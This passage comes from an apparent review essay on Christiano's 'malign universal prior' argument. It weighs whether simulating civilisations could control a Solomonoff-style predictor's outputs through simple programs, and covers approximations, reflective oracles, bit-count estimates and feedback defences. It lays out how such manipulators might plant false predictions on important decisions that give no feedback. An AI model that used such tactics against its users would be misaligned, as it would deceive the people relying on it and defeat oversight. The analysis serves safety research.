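So far Ann has had only one approximation to choose, but each method allows many versions. Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the complaint that the reference machine is arbitrary by citing a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Because universal priors for different machines never entirely rule out one another's hypotheses, the theorem implies that the priors' predictions converge as data accumulate, with probability 1 according to either prior. Defenders answer the complaint that the prior is uncomputable by saying that one can approximate it.

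The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that these answers undermine each other, as Sterkenburg also notes. By Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives probability zero to some infinite computable sequence. Two approximations can differ in which sequences they rule out, so one may give positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out. If that sequence arrives, the first approximation's predictions will converge on it, while the second may go on giving each correct bit no better than even odds forever. Neth also used a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give some probability to the same evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement. One could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but this would mean agreeing in advance to ignore certain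 computable patterns, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

Simulators may therefore have no single prior to target. Suppose Ann and Bob see the same data but use approximations with different time limits. A civilisation's program might have most of the weight in Ann's approximation and none in Bob's, and more data would not necessarily make the two agree. The simulators would have to learn which machine, limits and shortcuts a user had chosen. In Christiano's reply to Cohen, they study the intellectual history of other civilisations to find out which machines people define, and they could study approximations in the same way. But they could not influence a user whose approximation excludes their program, whatever that program outputs.

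Sterkenburg goes further and observes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the universal prior, given a suitable choice of universal machine and finite limits. One can build the machine so that, within those limits, it runs only that predictor. Knowing that someone approximates the universal prior is therefore not enough to tell whether simulators have any weight in her predictions, so anyone making the malign-prior argument has to specify the approximation.

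### People who reason from the prior

People who use the universal prior are hard to find. In an online discussion, someone asked a defender of Solomonoff induction for an example of anyone who had predicted anything with it, and the defender could not give one.

The people who come closest to using the prior are a few who apply it to anthropic questions, which concern how likely one is to be a particular observer. Wei Dai proposed this approach on a mailing list in the late 1990s, and Hal Finney and Christiano wrote about it later. It is usually called UDASSA, where UD stands for "universal distribution". Suppose Bob sees red and Sally sees blue in the same world. A theory of that world alone doesn't tell you which colour to expect, because you might be either of them. In the usual version of UDASSA, a program that outputs one person's experience first computes the world and then locates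 the person in it. If locating Bob takes fewer bits than locating Sally, you are more likely to be Bob.

These people reason in the abstract and treat programs that compute whole universes as the normal case. In this respect they fit Christiano's argument well. It is less clear that they can reach definite conclusions this way. They assume that the shortest programs divide neatly into a world and a way of finding someone in it, which nobody has proved, and their answers depend on how many bits an arbitrary machine needs to find each person. Some advocates have concluded that one is more likely to be running on a computer with thicker wires, but even that rests on guesses about programs that nobody has written down. Dai himself has since rejected the approach. A belief about which observer one is could affect a decision, such as how seriously to take the possibility of living in a simulation.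 But simulators who hoped to influence such a person would be relying on her to guess correctly what they had sent.

### Networks trained on random programs

Machines come closer to literally using the prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained neural networks to imitate Solomonoff induction by showing them the output of random programs. The programs used a minimal language with seven instructions and an alphabet of 17 symbols. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells, and could output up to 256 symbols. Each network received the output one symbol at a time and had to give probabilities for the next.

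Random programs produce each string with about the probability that the bounded prior assigns it. A network that minimises its log loss on enough of these strings must therefore reproduce the bounded prior's predictions, provided that it is large enough and the training succeeds. The team trained five kinds of network in three sizes, for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences.

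They tested the networks on 6,000 sequences. Larger networks did better, and all of them beat a reference score that the team had calculated using the programs behind the data, which the networks never saw. That score was only a loose standard, because the true optimum can't be computed. For a more exact test, the researchers trained networks on simpler data for which an optimal predictor is known. The largest Transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) matched the optimum on this data, but it failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those it had trained on. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on a separate set of 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The team said it could not guarantee that the networks had acquired the universality of Solomonoff induction.

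These networks are harmless as users of the prior, because no civilisation will evolve in 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells. Programs that simulate whole universes therefore have no weight in the distribution that the networks learned to imitate. Raising the limits would not change this soon. The researchers note that a network that copied programs step by step would need roughly as many layers as the programs have steps, although it could sometimes find shortcuts.

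Later work has varied the method. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) describes passing random noise through a random Turing machine, then passing the output through another, and so on. Under carefully controlled conditions, each round brings the data closer to the universal distribution, though the data need not reach it. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compression algorithm, which is closely related to Solomonoff induction. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* notes that a network trained on random programs ideally also has to learn the distribution they come from. It describes the ideal method for doing so, which is as uncomputable as Solomonoff induction.

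How closely does a trained network have to match the prior before it inherits the prior's problems? Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, take up the related question of which guarantees survive when training is imperfect, a question that Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, had emphasised as open. Let ρ be the trained predictor and suppose that its total log loss, averaged over data drawn from the universal mixture, is at most η bits worse than the mixture's own. Averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weight, its extra squared error is then at most η × ln 2, which is excellent. But for a single environment of weight w, the total error can be of the order of

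log(1/w) + η/w.

If η is a hundredth of a bit and w is 2^(−20), the first term is 20 and the second is more than 10,000. Li and Teng prove that errors this large occur for infinitely many environments.

Their proof shows why. If the mixture gives some opening data probability q, replacing the predictor's next N forecasts after those data with coin flips raises the average loss by at most q × N bits, because the data occur so rarely. If q is 2^(−100), replacing the next 2^90 forecasts adds less than a thousandth of a bit. A user's own data are a rare opening of this sort. A network could therefore match the universal prior almost perfectly on average and still predict something completely different after the user's data, the one place where simulators want to intervene. The honest hypothesis could disappear from the network's predictions just as easily as the simulators' hypothesis. *Understanding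 Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) similarly argues that a network can fit training data drawn from the universal prior and still behave in any way at all on inputs it hasn't seen, so researchers should study what a network is biased towards before training begins.

The choice of reference machine also matters. Li and Teng consider a predictor trained on data from one machine and tested on data from another. If programs for the two machines differ in length by at most c bits, the part of the error bound that comes from imperfect training can grow by a factor of 4^c. If c is 20, that factor is about a trillion.

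Large language models would be much more important users if they approximated the prior, since people already rely on them for decisions. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) describes them that way in its title, and Grau-Moya and colleagues say one could see the models' skill at picking up new patterns as a sign of rough approximation. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disagrees. Training a network to predict a fixed body of data more accurately does not give it a weighted mixture over programs. In the DeepMind experiment, that structure came from the random programs the researchers used to generate the data, and the training itself was ordinary.

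The objection seems sound when applied to Christiano's argument, which depends on short programs having weight because they are short. Good prediction alone doesn't show that a language model weights anything this way. A model could still come close to using the prior as people do, by reasoning in words about what the prior would predict. The commenter who imagined the module for locating oneself doubted that a system built from a language model would then act blindly on the answer. He expected it to notice which hypotheses contained manipulators and set those hypotheses aside, as he thought people could.

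## Whether simulators can predict users well enough to influence them

Even if someone like Ann exists, who approximates the universal prior and acts on the result, the simulators have to predict both what she will observe and how she will respond to a false prediction in order to influence her. But her behaviour depends partly on a prior that gives weight to the simulators' own universe, so they are trying to predict someone whose conclusions depend on their own actions.

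### A simulation that falls behind

nostalgebraist follows this loop one level at a time. The outermost level is the simulators' program, which computes a whole universe, most of it galaxies that have nothing to do with the plan. Somewhere in that universe, the simulators have built a computer that simulates Ann's universe, which is also mostly irrelevant galaxies. In one small part of her universe, Ann's machine is running a great many programs. One of them is the program in which the simulators live, and from there the sequence starts again.

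Each level runs more slowly than the one around it, because the irrelevant parts take up computing time too. Suppose the simulators' computer needs a thousand years to advance the inner copy of their universe by one year, and they switch it on when their universe is ten billion years old. The copy will take ten trillion years to reach the moment when they switched the computer on. If Ann's machine reads a bit from their universe at about that moment, they will not see what she does with it until trillions of years later.

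A simulation that starts later and runs more slowly than the original can never catch up with it. nostalgebraist concludes that by the time the simulation reaches a point where Ann's machine reads something the simulators might have controlled, it is too late for them to change it.

The simulators can work out Ann's early observations despite the slowdown. Until she first acts on the prior, nothing in her history depends on what it contains, so they don't have to simulate the programs her machine runs. nostalgebraist also allows that they might guess the output channel, since a channel her machine has read once will probably be read again. Deciding what to send is harder, because the simulators would have to forecast Ann's world at times their simulation hasn't reached, probably over an enormous span, and judge which false prediction would serve them there.

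The argument also assumes that Ann's machine runs the simulators' program. If she only reasons about the prior, there is no inner copy to wait for, and one commenter pointed out that the simulators could then simulate her reasoning quickly.

### Steering a search from inside it

nostalgebraist traces the difficulty to a more general one. When a search looks through a collection of things, it is hard to see how one member of the collection could steer it. If that member could predict the whole search, nobody would need the search, because they could consult that one member instead. A rough understanding might still be enough for control. The malign-prior argument therefore needs a gap between the computing power it takes to use the prior and the power it takes to understand the prior well enough to exploit it. nostalgebraist had seen no version of the argument that showed there was such a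 gap.

A critic in the comments thought gaps like this were common, because algorithms for the same problem usually differ greatly in efficiency. The critic gave the example of a government that recruits ten experts to advise it on a decision. One expert can guess which signals the government will use to decide whom to trust, and where some of the other experts are weak, and can shape the advice accordingly without building a copy of the government and hiring ten copies of the experts. Similarly, the simulators need a more efficient method of prediction than Ann's. The critic agreed that if her method were as efficient as possible, no program inside it could do better and the danger would disappear, but thought real methods were rarely that good.

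Another commenter objected that the other nine experts can make the same guesses. To predict the outcome, each expert has to think about nine rivals who are doing the same, and only one who is clearly better than the rest can expect to steer the decision. The critic answered that this is just a game in which everyone moves at once, and that people can play such games well even though each player has to anticipate the others.

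A third participant suggested that the experts might not need to model one another's minds. For example, several people might have to find the volume of a pyramid. One knows its height and some angles, another knows the areas of its faces, and each knows what kind of information the others have. Someone good at geometry can work out who will find the exact volume and who can only set limits on it. Simulators might similarly work out which kinds of civilisation are common and what those civilisations would do, though the participant called this speculative and knew of no proof.

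The pyramid seems to be an easier case than the prior, because its volume doesn't depend on what anyone expects, whereas the best message for a civilisation to send may depend on what others send. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth suggests that rival simulators might struggle to coordinate because they all live in computable universes and can't consult the universal prior, so they may find it hard to reason about one another.

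### Whether small errors stay small

The critic also defended treating the simulators' approximation of the prior as exact, arguing that competent simulators would approximate it well. nostalgebraist replied with a distinction from applied mathematics between two kinds of problems that contain a small quantity ε. In a regular perturbation problem, the solution for small ε is close to the solution for ε = 0, while in a singular one, the solution for any nonzero ε is different in kind.

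Two equations show the difference. When ε = 0, the equation x² + εx − 1 = 0 has the solutions 1 and −1. When ε = 0.01, they are about 0.995 and −1.005, so ignoring ε changes them only slightly. The equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has only one solution, 1, when ε = 0. When ε = 0.01, it has two, at about 0.99 and −101, and the second moves further away as ε gets smaller. nostalgebraist's own example is the boundary layer, a thin region of air next to an aeroplane wing. A theory that leaves it out will be badly wrong about how the air affects the wing.

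In the malign-prior argument, ε is the error in the simulators' approximation of the prior. If they could compute the prior exactly, the regress would end after one step, because the prior inside their simulation would be the same as the one outside. With an approximation, the simulated Ann uses a slightly different prior from the real Ann's. That prior contains slightly different simulators, who may need a rougher approximation of their own, and so on. The outcome at the outermost level depends on this whole series. nostalgebraist didn't know whether the series would settle down or the errors would grow until they swamped everything else, but argued that the idealised version hides the question. It is also unclear why ε should be small to begin with, since the prior is uncomputable.

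A simple model helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that each level adds an error of ε and multiplies the error from the level inside it by L. After n levels, the total is

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)).

If ε is 0.001 and L is one half, the total never exceeds 0.002. If L is 2, the total passes 1 after ten levels, which makes a predicted probability worthless. Whether the prediction is useful therefore depends on how sensitive each level is to the details of the next.

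The critic thought the sensitivity was probably low, and gave the example of a chess program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that judges moves by sampling how the game might continue. Ideally, the program would consider its opponent, who is considering the program, and so on to the end of the game. That is far too much to compute, but pretending that both sides play randomly beyond some depth works quite well, and a better guess about their moves works better. Chess players take turns, so this is not quite self-reference. But the critic added that the same approach usually finds the Nash equilibria of games with simultaneous moves, where the players' reasoning about each other has no natural end. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone.)

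The critic accepted that the malign-prior argument would fail if the problem were singular, but thought it probably wasn't, though not with much confidence. Whether it is singular may depend on what the simulators are trying to say. In chess, a rough idea of later play is often enough to choose a good move now, but a message that must contain exact bits for an exact date requires much more accuracy. One commenter saw no clear mechanism for such precise manipulation, but thought it conceivable that a civilisation would make its moral standards conspicuous in case anyone was simulating it.

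### Reflective oracles

Another way to study the loop is to change what the machines can do so that they can predict each other exactly. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is stable, because the loser would always have chosen differently. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither program ever finishes.

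In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An oracle that can tell which ordinary programs halt is no help here, because it cannot in general predict machines that consult it. A reflective oracle can. It takes a description of a machine, which may consult the same oracle, and a probability p, and answers whether the machine outputs a 1 with a probability greater than p. For machines that are certain to output a 0 or a 1, it follows three rules:

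- If the probability is above p, the answer is always yes.
- If the probability is below p, the answer is always no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such oracles exist. Some set of answers, called a fixed point, always agrees with how the machines behave when they receive those answers. They also showed that agents who use a reflective oracle to choose their actions play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of a game, some oracle produces it.

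Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that Solomonoff's predictor is harder to compute than the hypotheses it is meant to learn. Giving all the machines an ordinary oracle doesn't solve this, because the best predictor for these stronger machines needs an even stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor for the machines that consult it is itself one of those machines.

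Ann could therefore live in one of the universes that her prior covers, and so could simulators able to predict her. This avoids nostalgebraist's dilemma about computable and uncomputable universes, but Ann's prior is now a mixture over machines with an oracle rather than the universal prior. nostalgebraist had similarly warned that giving every program access to the universal prior would change the mixture over programs.

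*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies the idea to several agents who predict one another. Each starts with a prior that favours simple universes, and these universes include the agent itself. If the prior gives some weight to the true universe (a "grain of truth"), the agent's predictions converge on the truth, even about agents who are predicting it. Reflective oracles make this condition possible to meet, so a loop of mutual prediction can be coherent. But these agents learn by interacting, and the simulators never receive any response from Ann.

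### Doing the opposite, and doing what is predicted

Two small machines show what a reflective oracle's answers can and cannot reveal about someone who reacts to them. Each machine asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting a 1 is greater than one half. Let x be the probability that the machine outputs a 1, and let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes.

The contrary machine outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, so x = 1 − a. If x were more than one half, the oracle would have to answer yes, which would make x 0. If x were less, the oracle would have to answer no, which would make x 1. So x and a must both be one half. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this holds for every reflective oracle.

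The compliant machine outputs 1 if the oracle answers yes and 0 if it answers no, so x = a. There are three fixed points: x is 1 if the oracle answers yes, 0 if it answers no, and one half if it answers at random. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which of these occurs.

A commenter under nostalgebraist's post argued that the simulators would struggle to control the message that reaches Ann. If they can predict her prior, and it contains a simulation of them, they can look up their own future and then do something else. The commenter compared this to a time traveller who kills his own grandfather. The only consistent prediction is then a coin flip, so the message would be noise. If the simulators instead do what the oracle predicts, the message can be definite, but there is no way to know which message it will be.

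The critic replied that even this could convey a lot. If there are 2^100 possible actions and only two of them are fixed points, working out the fixed points provides 99 of the 100 bits needed to identify the action. The commenter doubted that an oracle could narrow down any choice that depended on its own answer. The critic pointed out that Nash equilibria often narrow down players' choices even though each player's choice depends on the other's, and the commenter conceded the point. But the commenter still wanted a formal model, and expected that any model in which messages got through would need implausibly strong assumptions.

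Ann is more likely than the simulators to behave like the contrary machine. The simulators seem to have little reason to, since they gain nothing by making their own message unpredictable. If they prefer to send a 1 whatever Ann expects, the only fixed point is a 1.

Suppose Ann will press a button, in view of her camera, if and only if the prior gives pressing a probability greater than one half. If simulators with 60 per cent of the weight predict that she will press it, the probability is at least 0.6 whatever the honest hypothesis predicts, so she presses it. The prediction comes true, and the simulators lose no weight. With only 40 per cent, they couldn't force this, because the honest hypothesis could predict that she won't press the button, and she then wouldn't.

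If Ann does the opposite of what the prior predicts, simulators with 60 per cent of the weight can still control her, provided they know her rule. If they want her to leave the button alone, they predict that she will press it. Conditioning then discards their program because the prediction was wrong, but she has done what they wanted. The contrary machine forces a coin flip only on a predictor that has to be right, and simulators who are willing to lose their weight can make one wrong prediction.

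Predicting Ann with reflective oracles also requires that she and the simulators consult the same oracle. If one oracle answers yes to the compliant machine and another answers no, simulators who rely on the first will be wrong about a user who relies on the second. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that players in general share an oracle. They suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Ann and a civilisation in another universe fit neither description.

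Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can make a series of guesses that converge on the right answers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this makes a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle easier to approximate than the original, because one can stop the program at any time and use its current guess. But as with the universal prior, nobody can tell how good the current guess is.

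### Finding the users

Simulators have to find a user before they can predict one. Christiano noted that his account of this search ignored limits on their computing power, and in 2018 a commenter argued that the omission mattered. Simulators might rule out universes that could never support life by general reasoning. But to choose their targets precisely, they would have to know whether a particular universe, with its particular random events, will ever produce agents who run Solomonoff induction and give it a lot of control.

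This resembles the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish, which no general procedure can answer. If the simulators have run a universe for a trillion years without finding a user, they can't be sure one won't appear later. The commenter also suspected that extra computing power would not help much, because most ways of providing it would make the simulators' output channel harder for them to find.

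The comparison seems right, but it shows only that the simulators can't make a complete list of universes without users, and their plan doesn't need one. If they run many universes in parallel for long enough, they will find any recognisable user in them, and a large sample would show them what users are typically like. They would still waste effort on empty universes and know too little about users who appear very late.

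Christiano was less concerned about the search than about cases where an exact simulation of a user's history would predict her data much better than general knowledge, but would take a great deal of computation. Even a slight disadvantage in prediction adds up. If the simulators lose a hundredth of a bit to the honest hypothesis for every bit that Ann observes, then after 40,000 observed bits they have lost 400 bits, which is their entire lead in Christiano's illustration of output channels. A video camera can produce 40,000 bits in less than a second. It is therefore risky to answer the slowdown argument by saying that simulators can infer Ann's behaviour without running her world, because the honest hypothesis does run it and may predict her data slightly better.

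Christiano accepted that, for this reason, the universal prior might be benign once conditioned on real data. He thought this probably wouldn't matter if some very large universes could run exact simulations and some of their inhabitants cared about universes like Ann's. He also thought it wouldn't protect an agent that reasons about the prior instead of computing it, because such an agent can't tell any better than the simulators can whether a simulated history is exactly right.

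## How much influence simulators gain when users are rare

Suppose that simulators can find users and predict what they will observe. Their programs gain more weight relative to the honest hypothesis when important decisions based on the universal prior are rare, because the simulators can then ignore nearly everything else.

### Two fractions

Let m be the share of the prior's weight that simulators control, and let f be the share held by honest programs whose output goes into an important decision made with the prior. Both are small. The share f is small because a program can read bits from any spot in any universe, and f includes only the programs that read from Ann's camera or something like it.

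Suppose that the simulators spread their messages over all the important uses in proportion to the honest weight of each, and that Ann's use makes up a fraction a of the total. The honest program for her data then has weight f × a, and the simulators' programs put weight m × a on the same data. After she conditions on what she has seen, the simulators' weight relative to the honest program's is

(m × a) / (f × a) = m / f.

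Ann's own fraction cancels out. Simulators lose weight by covering many users, as in the earlier example with a thousand users, but more users also make f larger, so the comparison already includes that loss.

If m is 2^(−30) and f is 2^(−50), the simulators lead by about a million to one (2^20). If m is 2^(−60) with the same f, the honest program leads by about a thousand to one (2^10). An f of 2^(−50) is roughly one in a quadrillion, a figure Christiano once used to illustrate how few strings might be worth influencing.

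Christiano derives the same comparison differently. Simulators who ran programs at random and copied the output would predict Ann as well as the universal prior does, but with only a small share of the weight, m. If they keep trying until they find an important use, they put 1/f times as much weight on each one. He thinks this gain is probably much larger than the factor of 1/m they need to make up. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds that the argument is closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all civilisations. One simple universe with willing inhabitants is enough if its weight exceeds f.

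A commenter objected that f can't be so small for important data. If a string is far more useful to predict than its complexity suggests, there should be a simple reason for this, and that reason should lead to a short program for the string that contains no civilisation. Christiano answered that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler to specify than any other place on Earth, just more important. A program could use that importance only by carrying out Cohen's direct search, which would also have to determine which reference machine the people there use. If that search has more weight than m, it outweighs the simulators however rare users are. Christiano agreed that the outcome depends on the constants.

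### Xu's estimates in bits

In 2020, Xu guessed that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine that suits a given civilisation of simulators. He also guessed, conservatively, that one decision in a thousand is important. Converting these figures to bits makes them easier to compare with his estimate for the simulators' program.

| Quantity | Xu's estimate | In bits |
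|---|---|---|
| Universes with a suitable reference machine | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 20–30 |
| Decisions with the prior that are important | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Program for a universe with simulators | 10–1,000 bytes | 80–8,000 |
| Information in the user's data | at least a megabyte | 8,000,000 |

The product of the two fractions is between 2^(−40) and 2^(−30). If f were only this product, the simulators would lose. Xu roughly estimates the length of their program at 128 bits, which would put them 88 to 98 bits behind the honest hypothesis. Even the shortest program in his range would leave them at least 40 bits behind.

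But both fractions leave out most of what makes important uses rare. Many programs don't compute universes at all, many universes have no observers, and many observers never think of the universal prior. Those who do will make most of their decisions without it. Xu goes through these steps when he estimates that the user's data contain at least a megabyte of information. If that megabyte added to the length of the honest hypothesis alone, the simulators would win by nearly eight million bits.

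The megabyte can't count against the honest hypothesis alone, though. A commenter pointed out that simulators compete with the true explanation of the data, which in an orderly universe is shorter than the data. Xu replied that he had meant a Kolmogorov complexity of one megabyte. But if no program shorter than a megabyte outputs Ann's data, the simulators' program must also be at least that long, counting the input bits that lead them to choose Ann. Xu's account allows for this, since he treats most of the megabyte as room for details that make simulators care about this particular decision. The simulators' advantage is whatever part of the honest program's length their own program can avoid.

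### The cost of locating the data

The description of where the data arise is most of what the simulators can avoid. Suppose Ann's laws of physics take 300 bits to describe, and picking out her camera and how it encodes light takes another 700. The honest program is then 1,000 bits long.

Specifying the simulators' universe and output channel takes 128 bits, by Xu's figure, and selecting histories in which they decide to act takes perhaps 10 more. Choosing Ann's universe from all the others takes the same 300 bits if the simulators choose universes in proportion to their simplicity. But they can find her camera by looking for important decisions. If her universe contains about a million of those, picking out hers takes 20 bits. The total is 458 bits, so the simulators lead by 542 bits.

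Now suppose that locating the camera takes only 100 bits. The honest program shrinks to 400 bits, and the simulators trail by 58 bits. The two sides break even when the location takes 158 bits. In this example the complexity of Ann's physics makes no difference, because it adds the same number of bits to both sides. The simulators win if pointing at a camera takes more bits than describing a second universe, whose inhabitants want to interfere, and then choosing among the uses they find.

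Nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify the location. One defender of the argument guesses that it takes more than 10,000 bits to specify a place in space and time, a way of reading the data, and the outcomes of all the relevant quantum events, compared with a few hundred bits for the laws of physics. Even if that guess is right, the simulators' advantage is smaller than it suggests, because they need some of those bits too. They can restrict their search to planets where life develops, which saves about 20 bits if one planet in a million qualifies, but they still have to choose among the inhabited planets. If Ann's data depend on thousands of chance events that have nothing to do with her being a user, the simulators have to match those events as well.

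Simulators also save bits on specifying the reference machine. Their own physics is simple in some languages and not in others, which gives them some information about which users they can reach. A program that searched directly for important decisions would lack this information and have to specify the machine.

The writer who made the 10,000-bit guess suspected that this saving would cancel out, because civilisations that are simple in one language might care mainly about worlds that are simple in the same language and neglect the user's world. Christiano tentatively replied that the honest hypothesis also has to describe the user's world in that language, so the penalty is the same for both sides. The writer then withdrew the objection.

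LessWrong writer Charlie Steiner complained in a review of Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that nobody had counted how many universes full of simulators there are among programs up to a given length, or how many people who make decisions with the prior there are among programs up to some other length. He called these the central questions and said that none of the counterarguments in Xu's post addressed them. He would have welcomed even an illustration of what goes wrong when someone tries to estimate the numbers.

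The complaint seems justified. Xu estimates the length of one program with simulators but gives no comparable estimate for users. Steiner also noticed that users need universes that allow enormous computations, so users and simulators might be in the same programs. In that case, m and f would not be independent, and it would be a mistake to guess a large value for one and a small value for the other without explaining why the same universes produce so many simulators and so few users.

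### Rare users are also a smaller prize

Rarity affects the simulators' motives as well as their weight. If only their programs and the honest ones survive conditioning, simulators control a share m / (m + f) of each important prediction. If every use has the same stakes, the total value of all the uses is proportional to f. The simulators' total influence is therefore proportional to

f × m / (m + f).

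This total is always less than the smaller of m and f, but at least half that value. When users are rare, it is close to f, so it falls almost in proportion as users become even rarer.

If m is 2^(−30) and f is 2^(−50), the simulators control all but about a millionth of each prediction. If users become a thousand times rarer, the simulators control all but about a billionth, which hardly helps them, and they have a thousandth as many decisions to influence. Simulators who start with little control don't gain overall either. If m is 2^(−60), reducing f from 2^(−50) to 2^(−60) raises their control of each prediction from about 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent but halves their total influence.

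However, some uses of the universal prior could matter far more than others. Xu mentions Christiano's idea that a desperate humanity might use the prior to construct a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that would then control the entire future. Simulators would have strong reason to care about even that single use. So a low f makes their potential influence small only if the few uses have ordinary stakes.

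In 2018 a critic of Christiano's argument doubted that simulators would bother to seek a small amount of influence. They would have to simulate all kinds of universes to find their targets, and they would share the influence with many rivals who have different values. The critic suggested they might prefer to use their computing power for something else they want, such as simulating happy copies of themselves. Xu answers that the effort required is fairly fixed and that simulators can spread it over many universes.

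Simulators can also save resources by acting only with some probability. In Christiano's example, a probability of 1 per cent reduces their weight by only about 7 bits. A civilisation that started with a lead of 20 bits would still be about 10,000 to one ahead, and would use a hundredth of the resources on average. It could act with a probability of one in 10,000 and still control 99 per cent of the prediction, but at one in a million its lead would be gone. A civilisation with a large lead can therefore pursue influence that would not be worth the resources needed to act with certainty.

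Christiano also thought that competition could not make the prior benign. If few simulators were trying to influence it, another simulator would gain a lot by joining them, so more would join. He expected this to continue until simulators had a large majority of the prior's weight.

In a toy calculation, simulators keep the same share of the weight when users become rarer. Suppose that the honest programs for important uses have one unit of weight in total, that controlling all those decisions is worth 1,000 units of resources, and that a civilisation must use one unit of resources for each unit of weight it adds. Civilisations gain by joining until the total weight reaches 1,000 units, of which 999 belong to simulators. If users become ten times rarer, the honest weight falls to 0.1 and the value of control falls to 100. Civilisations now gain by joining only until the total weight reaches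 100, of which 99.9 belong to simulators. The ratio is still 999 to one because the lower value of control deters nine-tenths of the simulators, and the honest weight has also fallen by nine-tenths.

The result depends on the search for users taking fewer resources as simulators put less effort into it. If the search requires some minimum amount of resources, a small enough prize won't be worth it to any simulator, and m drops to zero.

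Rival simulators could also cancel out one another's influence. Xu replies that weight falls so quickly with complexity that one simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior. If 100 universes are equally influential, he suggests, each could act with 1 per cent probability and receive a hundredth of the resources on average. This would work only if each universe chose at random which users to target. If it instead used random input bits to decide whether to act at all, the prior would include every outcome of that decision. All 100 universes would then send messages to every user, each with a hundredth of its former weight, and the messages would conflict as before.

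### Decisions that give feedback

A cautious user might rely on the prior only when she can check the results. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that enough data would remove the danger. In any computable world, Solomonoff induction eventually predicts as well as the best program, so simulators who keep making false predictions lose all their influence. Ann should therefore avoid the problem if she supplies enough data before asking for any predictions, but nobody can compute how much is enough.

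Wentworth noted that the guarantee doesn't cover worlds that contain another Solomonoff inductor or react to the inductor's output, because those worlds are not computable. Someone could copy the inductor, find out what it was about to predict, and make the opposite happen every time. AIXI has a similar problem, since its future observations depend on its own actions. He concluded that whether the prior is malign depends on the environment, and that simulators don't take over just because they are among the hypotheses.

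The size of the simulators' lead limits how many false predictions they can make. To control a yes-or-no prediction, the programs that mislead Ann have to outweigh all the others. If she then sees that the prediction was wrong, conditioning removes those programs, and at least half of the total weight with them. A lead of 20 bits therefore allows about 20 false predictions, and a lead of 542 bits allows about 542. Ann can tolerate that many mistakes if each one is small and she always finds out.

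Christiano replied that simulators could still cause trouble if some important decisions never give feedback and simulators can recognise those decisions. They could then predict accurately through any amount of training and mislead Ann only on those decisions. He agreed that malignness wouldn't matter if she got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe afterwards. The group that reads a person's conclusions a year early would not meet this condition, because they find out whether the prediction was right a year later, after they have acted on it.

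Wentworth and Christiano disagreed about what kind of feedback is necessary. Wentworth took it to mean the ability to tell which decision is correct. He argued that if people can do that for every class of decisions that simulators can recognise, they can put examples of each class into the training data without first having to learn from a disaster. Christiano answered that people also have to find the inputs on which the system would go wrong. If they can't do so in advance, they may not survive the first failure, or the first wave of failures if many systems receive such inputs at once.

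The weak point in the large-data argument seems to be that more data from everyday decisions does not test what simulators would do in an exceptional one. A user who could list all the exceptional cases beforehand would have little need for the prior.

Ann could instead stop and ask for help whenever hypotheses with enough weight disagree. Kosoy pointed out that a system that pauses at every tiny conflict will always pause, but one that ignores small conflicts may also ignore the honest hypothesis. Christiano thought the method would fail once malign hypotheses had more than 99.9999999 per cent of the weight, so the honest hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them. A threshold of one in a billion would therefore protect Ann against simulators with a lead of 20 bits, but not against a lead of 542.

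### Unimportant decisions

Another precaution is to use the prior only for things that nobody in another universe would care about. One commenter gave the example of examining 64-bit strings to check whether a random number generator works, and found it hard to imagine why an alien would want to bias the result. Simulators who imitate only the data behind important decisions would not single out such strings, so they would get no anthropic update there.

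Xu is less sure that unimportant decisions are safe. Some civilisations might value making good predictions for its own sake. They could concentrate on the versions of the prior that give them the most weight, and might outperform other programs in the long run. It is unclear whether they would do any harm. Xu suggests they might want to make the user's universe more predictable, but warns that guesses about the preferences of simulated civilisations are likely to be wrong.

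The precaution also depends on Ann keeping her uses separate. If she uses one camera for bus timetables all year and then uses the same stream to make a decision about a vaccine, simulators who care about the vaccine have a reason to imitate the whole stream, including the buses. Her trivial decisions would then give them a record of accurate predictions.

### A reference machine chosen at random

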